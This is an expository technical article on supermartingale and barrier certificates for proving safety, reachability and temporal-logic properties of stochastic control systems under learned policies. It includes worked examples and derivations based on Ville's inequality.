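# Supermartingale and barrier certificates for verifying learned control policies

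## Stochastic systems, learned policies and what a certificate proves

A supermartingale certificate is a function that assigns a value to each state of a random system, such that the expected value after one step is no higher than the current value. If the function is small where the system starts and large at every unsafe state, it gives a lower bound on the probability that the system stays safe. The bound holds for every permitted starting state and, in the strongest case, for runs of unlimited length.

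Engineers want such proofs largely because the rule that controls a robot or vehicle is now often a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error against a numerical reward. This training raises the average reward but does not establish how often the network fails, and nobody can determine this by inspecting its weights.

### The closed loop and its specifications

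At each step t = 0, 1, 2, … a discrete-time stochastic control system has a state xₜ, usually a short list of real numbers. A controller picks an action aₜ, chance supplies a disturbance ωₜ, and a known function f gives the next state:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ, ωₜ)

The disturbances are independent of one another and all follow the same known distribution. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) treats this kind of system as the simplest in a larger class where the state can also include a discrete mode.

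For a pendulum driven by a motor, the state is the angle and angular velocity, the action is the torque, and the disturbance is jitter in the motor. A policy π maps the state to an action, aₜ = π(xₜ). A neural policy for the pendulum is a network with two inputs and one output. With a fixed policy, the next state depends only on the present state and fresh noise, so the closed loop (the system with its policy built in) is a Markov process. Certificate methods rely on this property.

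Since the noise is random, a specification has to be a demand on probabilities. Let X₀ be the set of initial states, U the unsafe set and T the target set, and let p be the required probability. From every x₀ in X₀, the closed loop must satisfy one of these:

- Safety: P(xₜ is outside U for all t) ≥ p.
- Reachability: P(xₜ is in T for some t) ≥ p.
- Reach-avoid: P(for some t, xₜ is in T and no state up to time t is in U) ≥ p.

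The finite-horizon versions count only the steps up to some N. Many systems need this limit because their probability of staying safe for ever is zero. Lavaei and colleagues report a theorem that, for a closed and bounded safe set, this probability is zero from every state in the set exactly when the set contains no absorbing set, meaning a region in which some policy can hold the state for ever with probability 1. Their running example is a heated room with normally distributed noise in the temperature. At each step the noise has a tiny chance of pushing the temperature out of any given band, so no heater policy keeps the room between 17 and 23 degrees for ever. When the room starts between 19.5 and 20 degrees, they obtain a guarantee of about 95% that it stays between 17 and 23 for ten steps.

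### Ville's inequality

A nonnegative supermartingale is a sequence of random values M₀, M₁, M₂, … that never go below zero and satisfy

E[Mₜ₊₁ | M₀, …, Mₜ] ≤ Mₜ

The usual picture is a gambler's wealth in a game that is fair or worse than fair, played without credit. Ville's inequality limits how often such a gambler ever gets rich. If M₀ = 1, then for every δ between 0 and 1,

P(Mₜ ≥ 1/δ for some t) ≤ δ

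*Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) describes this using simulations. If we simulated a very large number of wealth histories, only a fraction δ would ever cross 1/δ, even if each ran for ever.

The result dates from 1939 and has a short proof. *SCARCE* (2026) proves it by stopping the process at its first crossing. Let τ be the first time at which Mₜ ≥ 1/δ, with τ = ∞ if there is no such time. Let Z be the process that equals M up to τ and stays at M's value at τ afterwards. Since M does not rise in expectation and Z is constant after τ, Z is also a nonnegative supermartingale. Its expected value at any fixed time N is therefore at most its starting value, 1.

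Now divide the runs according to whether the crossing came by time N. Where it did, Z stands at 1/δ or more. Where it did not, Z is at least 0. Therefore

1 ≥ E[Z at time N] ≥ (1/δ) · P(τ ≤ N)

and so P(τ ≤ N) ≤ δ. The bound does not contain N. As N grows, the event "a crossing by time N" widens into "a crossing at some time", and its probability stays at or below δ.

Freezing the process makes this bound stronger than Markov's inequality. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) makes the same comparison. Markov's inequality gives P(Mₜ ≥ 1/δ) ≤ δ for a single time t fixed in advance. Summing that bound over N steps gives Nδ, which is useless for long runs. With the frozen process, a run that crossed early and then fell back still counts as a crossing at time N, so applying the argument once bounds the probability of crossing at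 any time up to N.

The proof also needs the supermartingale to be nonnegative. In a fair game, a gambler with unlimited credit who doubles the stake after every loss until the first win ends up one unit ahead with probability 1. Nonnegativity rules out this strategy because the gambler can go into debt along the way.

### From whole runs to single states

To apply this to a control system, choose a nonnegative function W on states and follow its value along a run, Mₜ = W(xₜ). Because the closed loop is a Markov process, the expected next value depends only on the present state. So the sequence is a supermartingale, whatever the start, if

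E[W(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ W(x) for every state x

where the expectation is over the noise ω in one step. Time has dropped out. A question about infinitely many infinite runs has become an inequality about one step from each state, which Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, describe as reducing a global temporal property to a local expected-decrease condition. If W is at most 1 on the initial states and at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe ones, Ville's inequality gives safety with probability at least p.

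Their paper includes an example that can be worked by hand. A robot starts at distance 10 from its target. At each step it moves 0.01 closer with probability 3/4 or slips back 0.01 with probability 1/4, and it halts once it is within distance 1. The problem is to find the probability that it ever slips back as far as 10.05.

One possible certificate is W(x) = 3 to the power 100(x − 10). A forward step divides W by 3 and a slip multiplies it by 3, so the expected factor per step is (3/4)(1/3) + (1/4)(3) = 1, and the condition holds with equality. W starts at 1 and equals 3⁵ = 243 at distance 10.05. The probability of reaching that distance is therefore at most 1/243, or about 0.4%, which is almost exactly the true value. W(x) = x/10 is also a valid certificate, since the distance shrinks on average, but it is only 1.005 at distance 10.05, so it bounds the same probability at 99.5%. A certificate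 proves a bound on a probability, and how tight the bound is depends on the function used.

We learn even less when a function fails the condition. Giacobbe and colleagues add a slope to the robot's path, steepest at distance 5, where slipping becomes more likely. If the chance of a slip there is 0.6, the distance x grows on average near the steepest point, so x no longer certifies that the robot arrives. The robot still arrives with probability 1, because every step has some chance of moving it forward and it keeps returning from the flat ground behind the slope to try again. A different function, the expected number of steps remaining, does certify this.

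Ville's inequality alone cannot prove that a process reaches a target, because the process can stay below a threshold forever without reaching it. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) bases safety proofs on maximal inequalities such as Ville's, reachability proofs on the convergence theorem for nonnegative supermartingales, and reach-avoid proofs on both.

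### Simulation and finite abstraction

An alternative to a certificate is to run the policy many times and count the failures. Suppose 300 simulated runs from one starting state all stay safe. If the true failure probability were 1% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so we have 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1%. Lavaei and colleagues point out that such a statement involves two probabilities, a bound on the chance of violation and a confidence level, over the draw of the samples, that the bound holds. A certificate gives a bound on the chance of violation without a confidence level.

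Starting states are a bigger difficulty for simulation. Runs from randomly drawn starting states measure average performance, which can be excellent even if the policy performs badly from a small region of those states. Simulated runs also have to end, so they can't verify the infinite-horizon specifications without some further argument.

An advantage of simulation is that it needs only a simulator, not a formula for f. It also estimates the failure probability itself, whereas a certificate may give a bound as loose as the 99.5% above. Using both seems sensible, because a wide gap between the certified bound and the simulated frequency suggests that the certificate is poor or that the simulation has missed something.

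Finite abstraction is the older rigorous method for continuous systems. It divides the state space into cells, picks one representative point in each, and computes the probability of jumping from each point into every cell. The result is a finite Markov model, and standard model-checking software can compute the probability that it satisfies a specification. This probability matches the original system's to within a known error. One bound on that error is the product of the horizon N, the cell width, the volume of the region, and a constant for how sharply the transition density changes with the state. That constant grows without limit as the noise shrinks, so the bound is loosest for nearly deterministic systems.

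For the one-room heating example, with cells 0.005 degrees wide and 100 steps, Lavaei and colleagues get an error of up to 0.19 in the probability for a fixed policy. Their bound on the difference between the best achievable probabilities on the two models is 8.51, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. They note that refining the grid would improve these figures, and a different kind of error bound is much tighter on the same example.

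But refinement takes many cells. A band of two degrees at that resolution needs 400, and the same number per dimension means 160,000 for the pendulum and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for a system with six state variables. A certificate needs no finite model, and Abate says this could potentially ease the explosion in the number of states. That caution seems right, because finding the function is difficult and some methods for checking a neural certificate also use a grid. Abstraction also handles awkward nonlinear dynamics and complicated specifications without requiring a guess at the form of a certificate function.

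### Checking, finding and changing the policy

"Verification" can refer to tasks of very different difficulty. The narrowest is to decide, for a fixed policy π and a given candidate W, whether the inequalities hold at every state. If they do, π meets its specification, regardless of how W was found. A neural network can therefore serve as a certificate even though training doesn't guarantee that it satisfies the inequalities, as long as the final check is sound.

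Finding W for a fixed π is harder, and a failed search does not show whether the policy is safe. The policy may be unsafe, or it may be safe but have no valid certificate in the family of functions searched. The search may also have stopped too early.

The most ambitious task is to change the policy as well, adjusting π and W together until the check succeeds. The guarantee then applies to the new policy, which may collect less reward than the original. A control barrier certificate, a related approach from control theory, requires only that at each state some action satisfies the inequality. Abate explains that the action can be chosen afterwards by solving an optimisation problem, whereas other methods construct an explicit policy alongside the certificate.

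Control theorists had long proved stability with Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities that fall along every trajectory towards an equilibrium. They usually wrote these functions by hand from the physics of the system. In the 1960s Harold Kushner developed the stochastic version, in which the function need only fall in expectation. Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates for safety in 2004. With George Pappas, they later used the supermartingale property to bound the probability that a stochastic system ever reaches an unsafe set. For polynomial systems, they could find the certificate by convex optimisation.

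Computer scientists had their own method for proving that a loop ends, which was to find a ranking function, a quantity that falls on each pass through the loop. In 2013 Aleksandar Chakarov and Sriram Sankaranarayanan extended this idea to programs that make random choices. Abate, Giacobbe and Diptarko Roy developed neural certificates for such programs in 2021. By 2023 Đorđe Žikelić, Mathias Lechner and colleagues were training a control policy and its reach-avoid certificate together.

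## Certificates for safety: stochastic barrier functions

A stochastic barrier function B limits the probability that the closed loop ever enters the unsafe set U. Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *StochasticBarrier.jl*, a software toolbox for finding such functions, state three conditions, with constants η and β that are not negative:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x, and B(x) ≥ 1 for every x in U.
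- B(x) ≤ η for every x in the initial set X₀.
- E[B(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ B(x) + β for every x outside U.

If all three hold, then from every starting state in X₀

P(xₜ is outside U for t = 0, …, N) ≥ 1 − (η + Nβ)

The bound on the probability of failure is η for the initial state plus β for each of the N steps. To prove safety with probability at least p, we need η + Nβ ≤ 1 − p. For 1,000 steps with p = 99%, β can be at most 0.00001.

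Suppose a vehicle's sideways error follows xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + 0.1ωₜ, where the policy removes a tenth of the error at each step and ωₜ is standard normal noise. An error of 1 or more in either direction is unsafe, and the vehicle starts within 0.1 of the centre line. With B(x) = x², the expected next value of B is 0.81x² + 0.01, which is at most B(x) + 0.01, so β = 0.01. B is at most 0.1² = 0.01 at the start, so η = 0.01. The vehicle therefore stays safe for 50 steps with probability at least 1 − (0.01 + 50 × 0.01) = 0.49.

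B must be nonnegative everywhere, even at states the loop rarely visits. Normally distributed noise can carry the state anywhere, so a polynomial that is negative far away would lower the expected value of B and make an unsafe loop look safe.

### Deriving the bound

Fix a starting state in X₀ and let τ be the first time the loop is in U. Until τ, follow the quantity

Mₜ = B(xₜ) + (N − t)β

and from τ onwards hold M at the value it had at τ. The term (N − t)β is a reserve that covers the permitted rises in B over the remaining steps. While the loop is safe, B rises by at most β in expectation and the reserve falls by exactly β, so

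E[Mₜ₊₁ | x₀, …, xₜ] ≤ B(xₜ) + β + (N − t − 1)β = Mₜ

M is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale up to time N, and it starts at η + Nβ or less. If the loop enters U by time N, M freezes at 1 or more, because B is at least 1 there and the reserve is nonnegative. By Ville's inequality, M reaches 1 with probability at most its starting value, so the loop enters U by time N with probability at most η + Nβ. Because M freezes when the loop enters U, the expected-decrease condition can ignore unsafe states.

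*Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates* (Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani, 2019) traces the result to a theorem in Kushner's 1967 book.

### Unlimited horizons

When β = 0, the reserve is zero and the argument no longer depends on N. B is then a rescaled version of the supermartingale certificate from the previous section, and the loop stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − η.

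For many systems no useful B of this kind exists, because persistent normally distributed noise eventually drives the state out of any bounded safe set, as in the heated room. If the chance of leaving in one step is at least ε > 0 from every safe state, the state stays safe for N steps with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which tends to zero as N grows. A barrier with β = 0 would prove that the state stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − η. Since that probability is zero, η must be at least 1 and the bound is trivial.

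The absorbing-set theorem in the previous section is the general form of this fact, and *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves one direction. Let m > 0 be the highest probability of staying safe forever, and take a state that attains it. This state's probability is the average of the probabilities at the possible next states, none of which exceeds m. The average can equal m only if the next state also attains m with probability 1. The states that attain m therefore form a set that the loop never leaves. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) calls a set "simple" if it has no nonempty subset of this kind.

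A survival probability of zero over infinite time may matter little in practice. In the vehicle example, noise must exceed ten standard deviations to push the vehicle from the centre line to an error of 1 in one step, and the probability of this is about 10⁻²³. The vehicle will still leave the safe band eventually, but the true probability that it leaves within 50 steps is below 0.1%. Researchers therefore usually fix a finite horizon, as *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (2023) does for the related question of whether a state stays bounded.

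Barriers with β = 0 exist when the noise is bounded and the policy can contain it, or when the noise fades as the state settles. If the vehicle's error instead follows xₜ₊₁ = (0.9 + 0.3ωₜ)xₜ, the noise shrinks with the error. The expected next value of x² is then (0.81 + 0.09)x² = 0.9x², and the probability of ever reaching an error of 1 is at most 1%. Lavaei and colleagues note that a 2019 result with an infinite-horizon guarantee likewise assumes that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium.

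### Contractive barriers

The additive bound reaches zero at N = (1 − η)/β, after 99 steps in the vehicle example. But x² doesn't keep growing there. The policy shrinks it by a factor of 0.81 at each step before the noise adds 0.01, and its expected value levels off at about 0.05. A contractive barrier makes use of this through the condition

E[B(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ αB(x) + β for every x outside U, with α < 1

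Kushner studied this condition too, and Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, brought it into the search for barriers. When α + β ≤ 1, the guarantee becomes

P(safe for N steps) ≥ (1 − η)(1 − β)ᴺ

A short induction proves it. Let Sₙ(x) be the probability of staying safe for n more steps from x. The claim is that Sₙ(x) ≥ (1 − B(x))(1 − β)ⁿ. For n = 0 this holds because S₀ is 1 on safe states, while on unsafe ones 1 − B is zero or negative. If it holds for n, then averaging over the next state gives

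Sₙ₊₁(x) ≥ (1 − αB(x) − β)(1 − β)ⁿ

and the first factor is at least (1 − B(x))(1 − β) whenever α ≤ 1 − β.

The contractive formula raises the vehicle's guarantee over 50 steps from 49% to 60%, and it still gives 37% after 99 steps. The heated-room guarantee of about 95% over ten steps also came from this formula. When we rescale the function found by Lavaei and colleagues so that its unsafe threshold is 1, η is about 0.030 and β about 0.00225. With these values, the contractive formula gives 94.9% and the additive formula gives 94.8%. The choice matters little for short runs, but over 1,000 steps the contractive bound is 10% and the additive one gives no guarantee.

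The factor α does not appear in the guarantee, so a stronger contraction than α = 1 − β does not improve it for the same β. At α = 1 − β, the condition requires the safety margin h = 1 − B, a form many control engineers use, to keep at least a fraction 1 − β of its value in expectation at each step. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) describes the corresponding bound on risk as depending on the initial "safety fraction", the starting value of h divided by its maximum, and approaching 1 over time.

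If α + β > 1, Santoyo and colleagues bound the probability of failure by

ηαᴺ + (1 − αᴺ)β/(1 − α)

which tends to β/(1 − α), a number above 1, so this version can help only over short horizons. Its proof uses a reserve again, this time with weights that change at each step. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) builds its supermartingale in the same way but leaves the weight free, to tighten the bound afterwards.

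### Conditions over several steps

A function can fail the one-step condition but still decrease over several steps. For example, suppose a loop swaps two coordinates and multiplies one by 1.2 and the other by 0.6, so that (x, y) becomes (1.2y, 0.6x). The function x² + y² can rise by 44% in one step, but it always falls by almost half over two steps.

A k-inductive barrier, introduced in 2022, allows for this. B may rise by β in expectation at any single step, provided that its expected value k steps later is at most its present value. To bound the risk, split the run into k interleaved sequences, the first made of times 0, k, 2k, … and the next of times 1, k + 1, 2k + 1, …. Along each of them B is a supermartingale, and the one that begins at time i starts at an expected value of η + iβ or less. Ville's inequality applies to each, and adding the results gives

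P(the loop ever enters U) ≤ kη + k(k − 1)β/2

This bound doesn't depend on N, so it holds over an unlimited horizon even when β > 0. However, the factor k makes it looser, because each of the k sequences adds its own risk. The method also can't produce a guarantee for a system whose probability of staying safe forever is zero.

Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, replace the single function with several. Their interpolation-inspired barrier consists of functions B₀, B₁, …, B_ℓ, all nonnegative and all at least 1 on U. B₀ is at most η on the initial states. At each of the first ℓ steps the proof moves to the next function in the list, and the condition is

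E[Bᵢ₊₁(next state)] ≤ rᵢBᵢ(x)

for some positive constant rᵢ. Only the last function has to be a supermartingale. Summing the risks of the early steps and applying Ville's inequality to the last function gives a failure probability of at most η(1 + r₀ + r₀r₁ + … + r₀r₁⋯r_ℓ₋₁).

The benefit is that simple functions can replace a complicated one. In the swapping example, x² + 2y² falls at every step and needs no k-induction, but a search limited to unweighted sums would miss it. Oumer and colleagues test this on the system xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + 0.05ωₜ, with states in [0, 3], starting states between 2 and 2.3, and an unsafe band from 1.6 to 1.9. A single cubic polynomial proves that the system is safe with probability at least 0.006, and a single polynomial of degree ten raises this bound to 0.389. Two cubics give 0.141 and three give 0.27. Adding k-induction with k = 2 to three cubics raises the bound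 to 0.395, and the paper's constants for four cubics with k = 3 give about 0.495. Without interpolation, k-induction found no cubic certificate for any k up to 4.

These figures show how the choice of functions affects the bound, but they need care as proofs. The state soon settles near 0, where the noise pushes it below zero about half the time. The paper then freezes the process at its last state inside [0, 3], so the unlimited horizon runs only until the first exit from that interval. The second of the two published cubics, 0.633x³ − 0.849x² + 0.364x, is negative just below zero. At x = 0 it satisfies the supermartingale condition only if the expected next value includes those negative values. For the frozen process, the expected value rises by about 0.006, which breaks the condition.

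### Continuous time

Physical systems move continuously, and a discrete-time barrier does not cover what happens between steps. The usual continuous model is a stochastic differential equation,

dx = b(x)dt + σ(x)dW

where b is the drift (the average motion under the policy), W is Brownian motion and σ sets how strongly the noise acts in each direction. The generator L, the expected rate of change of B along the random motion, replaces the one-step expectation:

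LB(x) = ∇B(x) · b(x) + ½ tr(σ(x)σ(x)ᵀ∇²B(x))

The first term is the change in B along the drift. The second is the effect of the noise, which depends on the matrix of second derivatives ∇²B because symmetric noise raises the average of a function that curves upwards. For dx = −x dt + s dW and B(x) = x², the generator is −2x² + s².

The barrier condition becomes LB(x) ≤ β at every safe state, and the failure probability over a time N is again at most η + Nβ. Santoyo and colleagues also show that under the contractive condition LB ≤ −κB + β with κ ≥ β, the loop stays safe with probability at least (1 − η)e^(−βN). The condition can also let the barrier grow in proportion to its own value. For LB ≤ κB + β with κ > 0, *A New Framework for Bounding Reachability Probabilities of Continuous-time Stochastic Systems* (2023) bounds the failure probability by e^(κN)η + (β/κ)(e^(κN) − 1). This bound can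 be useful for an unstable system over a short time.

Checking the generator condition requires only derivatives of B, whereas checking the discrete condition requires an average over all the noise. But B must have second derivatives, and these don't exist at the kinks of a neural network built from the common ReLU units.

### Why the bounds are loose

A barrier can give a poor bound because the form of the inequality is too crude or because the function is badly chosen. An example in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (Xue, 2026) isolates the effect of the inequality. A particle driven by standard Brownian motion starts within 0.1 of the centre of the interval from −1 to 1. The exact probability that it leaves the interval within one time unit is at most 0.634.

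No barrier satisfying the additive condition can give a failure bound below 1 for this particle. Starting from 0, the particle takes one time unit on average to leave. Over that time, B must rise from B(0) to at least 1 at an expected rate of at most β, so B(0) + β ≥ 1 and the bound η + Nβ is at least 1. The contractive condition can give a smaller bound. The function B(x) = 1 − cos(πx/2) satisfies it with κ = β = π²/8 and bounds the failure probability by 0.712.

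To remove the rest of the gap, Xue lets the barrier depend on the time remaining, s, as well as on the state. Inside the safe set, B(x, s) must satisfy ∂B/∂s ≥ LB. It must also be at least 1 on the boundary of the safe set, nonnegative at s = 0, and at most the permitted failure probability on the initial states at s = N. The exact failure probability satisfies the differential inequality with equality. Shifting it slightly in time and adding a small growing term makes all the inequalities strict, so a close enough polynomial approximation also satisfies them. A polynomial certificate therefore exists whenever the true failure probability is strictly below the permitted one.

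In 2021 Lavaei and colleagues listed necessary and sufficient conditions for barriers as an open problem. Xue's theorem solves it for finite horizons in continuous time, but under assumptions that exclude many machines. The theorem requires noise to act in every direction at every state, which rules out a motor-driven pendulum where noise enters through the torque and directly disturbs only the velocity. The theorem also gives no upper bound on the degree of the polynomial.

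The choice of function affects how tight the bound is. In the vehicle example, where the true failure probability over 50 steps is below 0.1%, replacing x² with x⁴ and keeping the additive condition lowers the proven limit from 51% to about 10%. Oumer and colleagues tested a more extreme case, in which the noise would have to exceed nine standard deviations for the system to land in the unsafe band on the first step, yet the degree-ten polynomial only proves a failure limit of 61%. They attribute the weak bounds to reachable states lying close to the unsafe set. The difficulty seems to be the function's shape, since it must drop from 1 at 1.9 to a small value at 2, and low-degree polynomials don't bend that sharply. Mazouz and colleagues report some cases where their toolbox, which can also search over piecewise constant functions, proves a safety probability of 1.0, while its closest competitor,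 limited to polynomials, proves 0.

A crude inequality and a poor choice of function are not always separate problems. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* replaces Ville's inequality with Freedman's, which also accounts for how far the process can jump in one step and how much it varies. This can give far tighter bounds when the steps are small. But the standard proof of Freedman's inequality applies the supermartingale argument to an exponential of the original process, so one can get a similar gain by keeping Ville's inequality and choosing an exponential barrier, as with the robot in the previous section.

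## Certificates for reaching a goal and for temporal-logic specifications

To prove that the closed loop reaches its target, we need a function that keeps falling, on average, until it does.

### Ranking supermartingales

A ranking supermartingale for a target set T is a function W that satisfies two conditions for some constant ε > 0:

- W(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
- E[W(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ W(x) − ε for every x outside T.

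If both hold, the closed loop reaches T with probability 1 from any starting state x₀, and the expected number of steps is at most W(x₀)/ε.

To prove this, let τ be the first time the loop is in T, and fix some time N. The loop takes min(τ, N) steps before it arrives or the time runs out, and each of these steps lowers the expected value of W by at least ε. Since W cannot go below zero,

0 ≤ W(x₀) − ε · E[min(τ, N)]

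and so E[min(τ, N)] ≤ W(x₀)/ε. The right-hand side doesn't contain N, so letting N grow gives E[τ] ≤ W(x₀)/ε. If τ were infinite with any positive probability, its average would be infinite too, so the loop arrives with probability 1.

For the robot from the first section, without the slope, Giacobbe and colleagues use the distance itself, W(x) = x. The distance starts at 10 and falls by an average of 0.005 per step until the robot halts at distance 1, so the expected number of steps is at most 10/0.005 = 2,000. The function W(x) = x − 1 also works, because it is nonnegative at every distance the robot can occupy, and it lowers the bound to 1,800. This is the exact expected number of steps, since the robot covers a distance of 9 at an average of 0.005 per step.

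The same ε has to work at every state. Suppose a loop halves its state at each step, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ/2, and the target is x = 0. W(x) = x decreases at every positive state, but the loop never reaches the target because the decreases shrink towards zero. If we widen the target to all x up to 0.01, each decrease outside it exceeds 0.005, so the proof works with ε = 0.005.

### Reach-avoid supermartingales

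Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, combined this argument with the safety argument in a single function, which they designed so that a neural network could represent it. A reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM) for a required probability p < 1 satisfies four conditions:

- W(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
- W(x) ≤ 1 for every x in the initial set X₀.
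- W(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) for every x in the unsafe set U.
- For some ε > 0, E[W(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ W(x) − ε at every x outside T where W(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

For p = 0.99, the threshold 1/(1 − p) is 100, so W must grow at least a hundredfold along any run that becomes unsafe.

If such a W exists, then from every state in X₀ the loop reaches T without entering U with probability at least p. The proof by Žikelić and colleagues uses the convergence theorem for supermartingales, but the ranking argument above can replace that theorem. Let σ be the first time at which the loop is in T or W is at least 1/(1 − p). Before σ, W falls by at least ε per step in expectation, so E[σ] ≤ W(x₀)/ε ≤ 1/ε. Therefore σ is finite with probability 1.

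W frozen at time σ is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 or less, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/(1 − p) is at most 1 − p. In all other runs, the loop stopped because it was in T. W stayed below the threshold until then, and W is at or above the threshold in every unsafe state, so the loop never entered U on the way.

As an example, suppose the robot must get from distance 10 to distance 1 without ever slipping back to 10.05, with probability at least 99%. We can average the first section's two certificates for this robot, one of which rises steeply towards 10.05 while the other falls on average:

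W(x) = ½ · 3^(100(x − 10)) + x/20

At distance 10, W equals 1. At 10.05 it equals 121.5 + 0.5025, or about 122, which is above 100. Its expected value falls by 0.005/20 = 0.00025 per step, entirely because of the second term. So W is a RASM for p = 0.99, and the robot takes at most 4,000 steps on average to arrive or cross the threshold.

The threshold grows quickly with p, from 1,000 at 99.9% to a million at 99.9999%, so some later methods work with the logarithm of W.

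At p = 1 the threshold is infinite, and Žikelić and colleagues exclude this case unless there are no unsafe states. One can still prove a reach-avoid specification with probability 1 by finding a safe region that the loop never leaves and a ranking supermartingale on that region. The normally distributed noise that made permanent safety impossible in the heated room is less of an obstacle to proving a reach-avoid specification, because the proof only has to cover the time until the loop reaches the goal.

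### Streett automata and the product system

Some tasks never end. For example, a patrol robot may have to return to its charger every time its battery runs low. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such requirements by joining statements about single states with operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". The robot's specification is "always, if the battery is low, then eventually the robot is at the charger".

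One can translate each formula into an automaton to avoid inventing a new kind of certificate for it. An automaton has finitely many states, which record the relevant part of the run's history. Two states are enough for the patrol robot. The automaton moves to "waiting" when the battery is low and the robot is away from the charger, and back to "served" when the robot reaches the charger.

A deterministic Streett automaton also has a list of pairs (A, B), where A and B are sets of automaton states, so B in this section is not a barrier function. The automaton accepts a run if, for every pair, the run visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often. The patrol robot needs one pair, with A = {waiting} and B = {served}. An accepted run that keeps returning to "waiting" must also keep returning to "served", so no request stays open for ever.

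Such pairs cover the specifications of the earlier sections too:

- Visiting a set B again and again: let A contain every state outside B.
- Eventually staying out of a set A for good: let B be empty.
- Reaching a target: let A be the automaton state "not there yet" and let B be empty.
- Avoiding an unsafe set: let A be the automaton state "has been unsafe", which the automaton never leaves, and let B be empty.

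Streett automata can express every ω-regular specification, a class that contains all of LTL.

Joining the automaton to the closed loop gives a product system whose states are pairs (x, q), where x is the physical state and q is the automaton state. Noise still drives x, and q updates by a fixed rule, so the product is again a Markov process. A policy can also read q and use it as memory, for instance to head for the charger only while a request is open. The sets A and B become sets of product states, and the formula becomes a condition on which of these sets the process visits infinitely often. Below, x stands for a state of the product.

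### Streett supermartingales

Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, state the conditions for one pair (A, B). They need a supporting invariant I, a set that contains the starting states and that the loop never leaves. A Streett supermartingale is a nonnegative function W on I such that, for some ε > 0,

- E[W(next state)] ≤ W(x) − ε for every x in I that lies in A but not in B.
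- E[W(next state)] ≤ W(x) for every x in I that lies in neither A nor B.

There is no condition on the states in B. If such a W exists, the loop satisfies the pair with probability 1.

The proof extends the ranking argument. From any state x in I, the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B is at most W(x)/ε, because each such visit lowers the expected value of W by at least ε and no other step before B raises it. The number of visits is therefore finite with probability 1. A run that violates the specification visits A infinitely often after its last visit to B, at some time t. By the bound, this has probability zero for each fixed t. There are countably many values of t, so the probability of violating the specification is also zero.

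For the patrol robot, let W be the distance to the charger while the automaton is in "waiting", and 0 while it is in "served". If the robot approaches the charger by 0.005 per step on average, W is a Streett supermartingale with ε = 0.005. When the battery next runs low, W may jump from 0 to any distance, which is allowed because "served" belongs to B.

With a supporting invariant, we don't have to check the conditions at states that never occur. We already needed one in the ranking example, because x − 1 is negative at distances below 1, where the robot never goes. Finding the exact set of reachable states is usually infeasible, but any larger set containing them works if the loop cannot leave it and W meets the conditions on all of it.

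With several pairs, one finds a separate W for each. If each pair holds with probability 1, then all of them hold together with probability 1.

### From probability 1 to a lower bound

A real system often satisfies its specification with probability 0.99 but not 1. Two methods from 2025 handle this case with a two-part proof. The first part shows that the system stays in a region I with probability at least p, and the second shows that a run that stays in I satisfies the specification with probability 1. The system therefore satisfies the specification with probability at least p.

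The region I is now a stochastic invariant, which the loop may leave only with limited probability. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, certify it with a nonnegative function W₀ that is at least 1 outside I and does not rise in expectation inside it. W₀ is a safety certificate in which every state outside I counts as unsafe, so the loop leaves I with probability at most W₀(x₀). A second function then has to satisfy the probability-1 conditions only at states in I.

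Their example is a gambler who wins one unit with probability 0.51 and loses one with probability 0.49, starts with 10 units, and stops on reaching 0. The gambler goes broke with probability (49/51)¹⁰, about 0.670. To certify a lower bound on this, choose a ceiling y and let I be the fortunes from 0 to y − 1. The first function,

W₀(x) = (1 − (49/51)ˣ) / (1 − (49/51)ʸ)

is the exact probability of reaching y before 0. The second is W₁(x) = y − x, which falls by 0.02 per step on average. It may look odd that W₁ falls as the gambler gets richer, when the aim is to prove ruin. But all it has to prove is that the fortune cannot stay strictly between 0 and y for ever. If it never reaches y, it must reach 0.

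The certified probability of ruin is about 0.62 with y = 50 and about 0.664 with y = 100. No finite ceiling gives the exact value, because a gambler who reaches y can still lose everything later, and those runs count as failures in the certificate.

The method of Abate and colleagues applies to any specification that is unaffected by adding or deleting a finite stretch at the start of a run. Streett conditions have this property, because doing so cannot change what happens infinitely often. The method also gives upper bounds, because the negation of an LTL formula is also an LTL formula. If the negation holds with probability at least 0.3, the original holds with probability at most 0.7.

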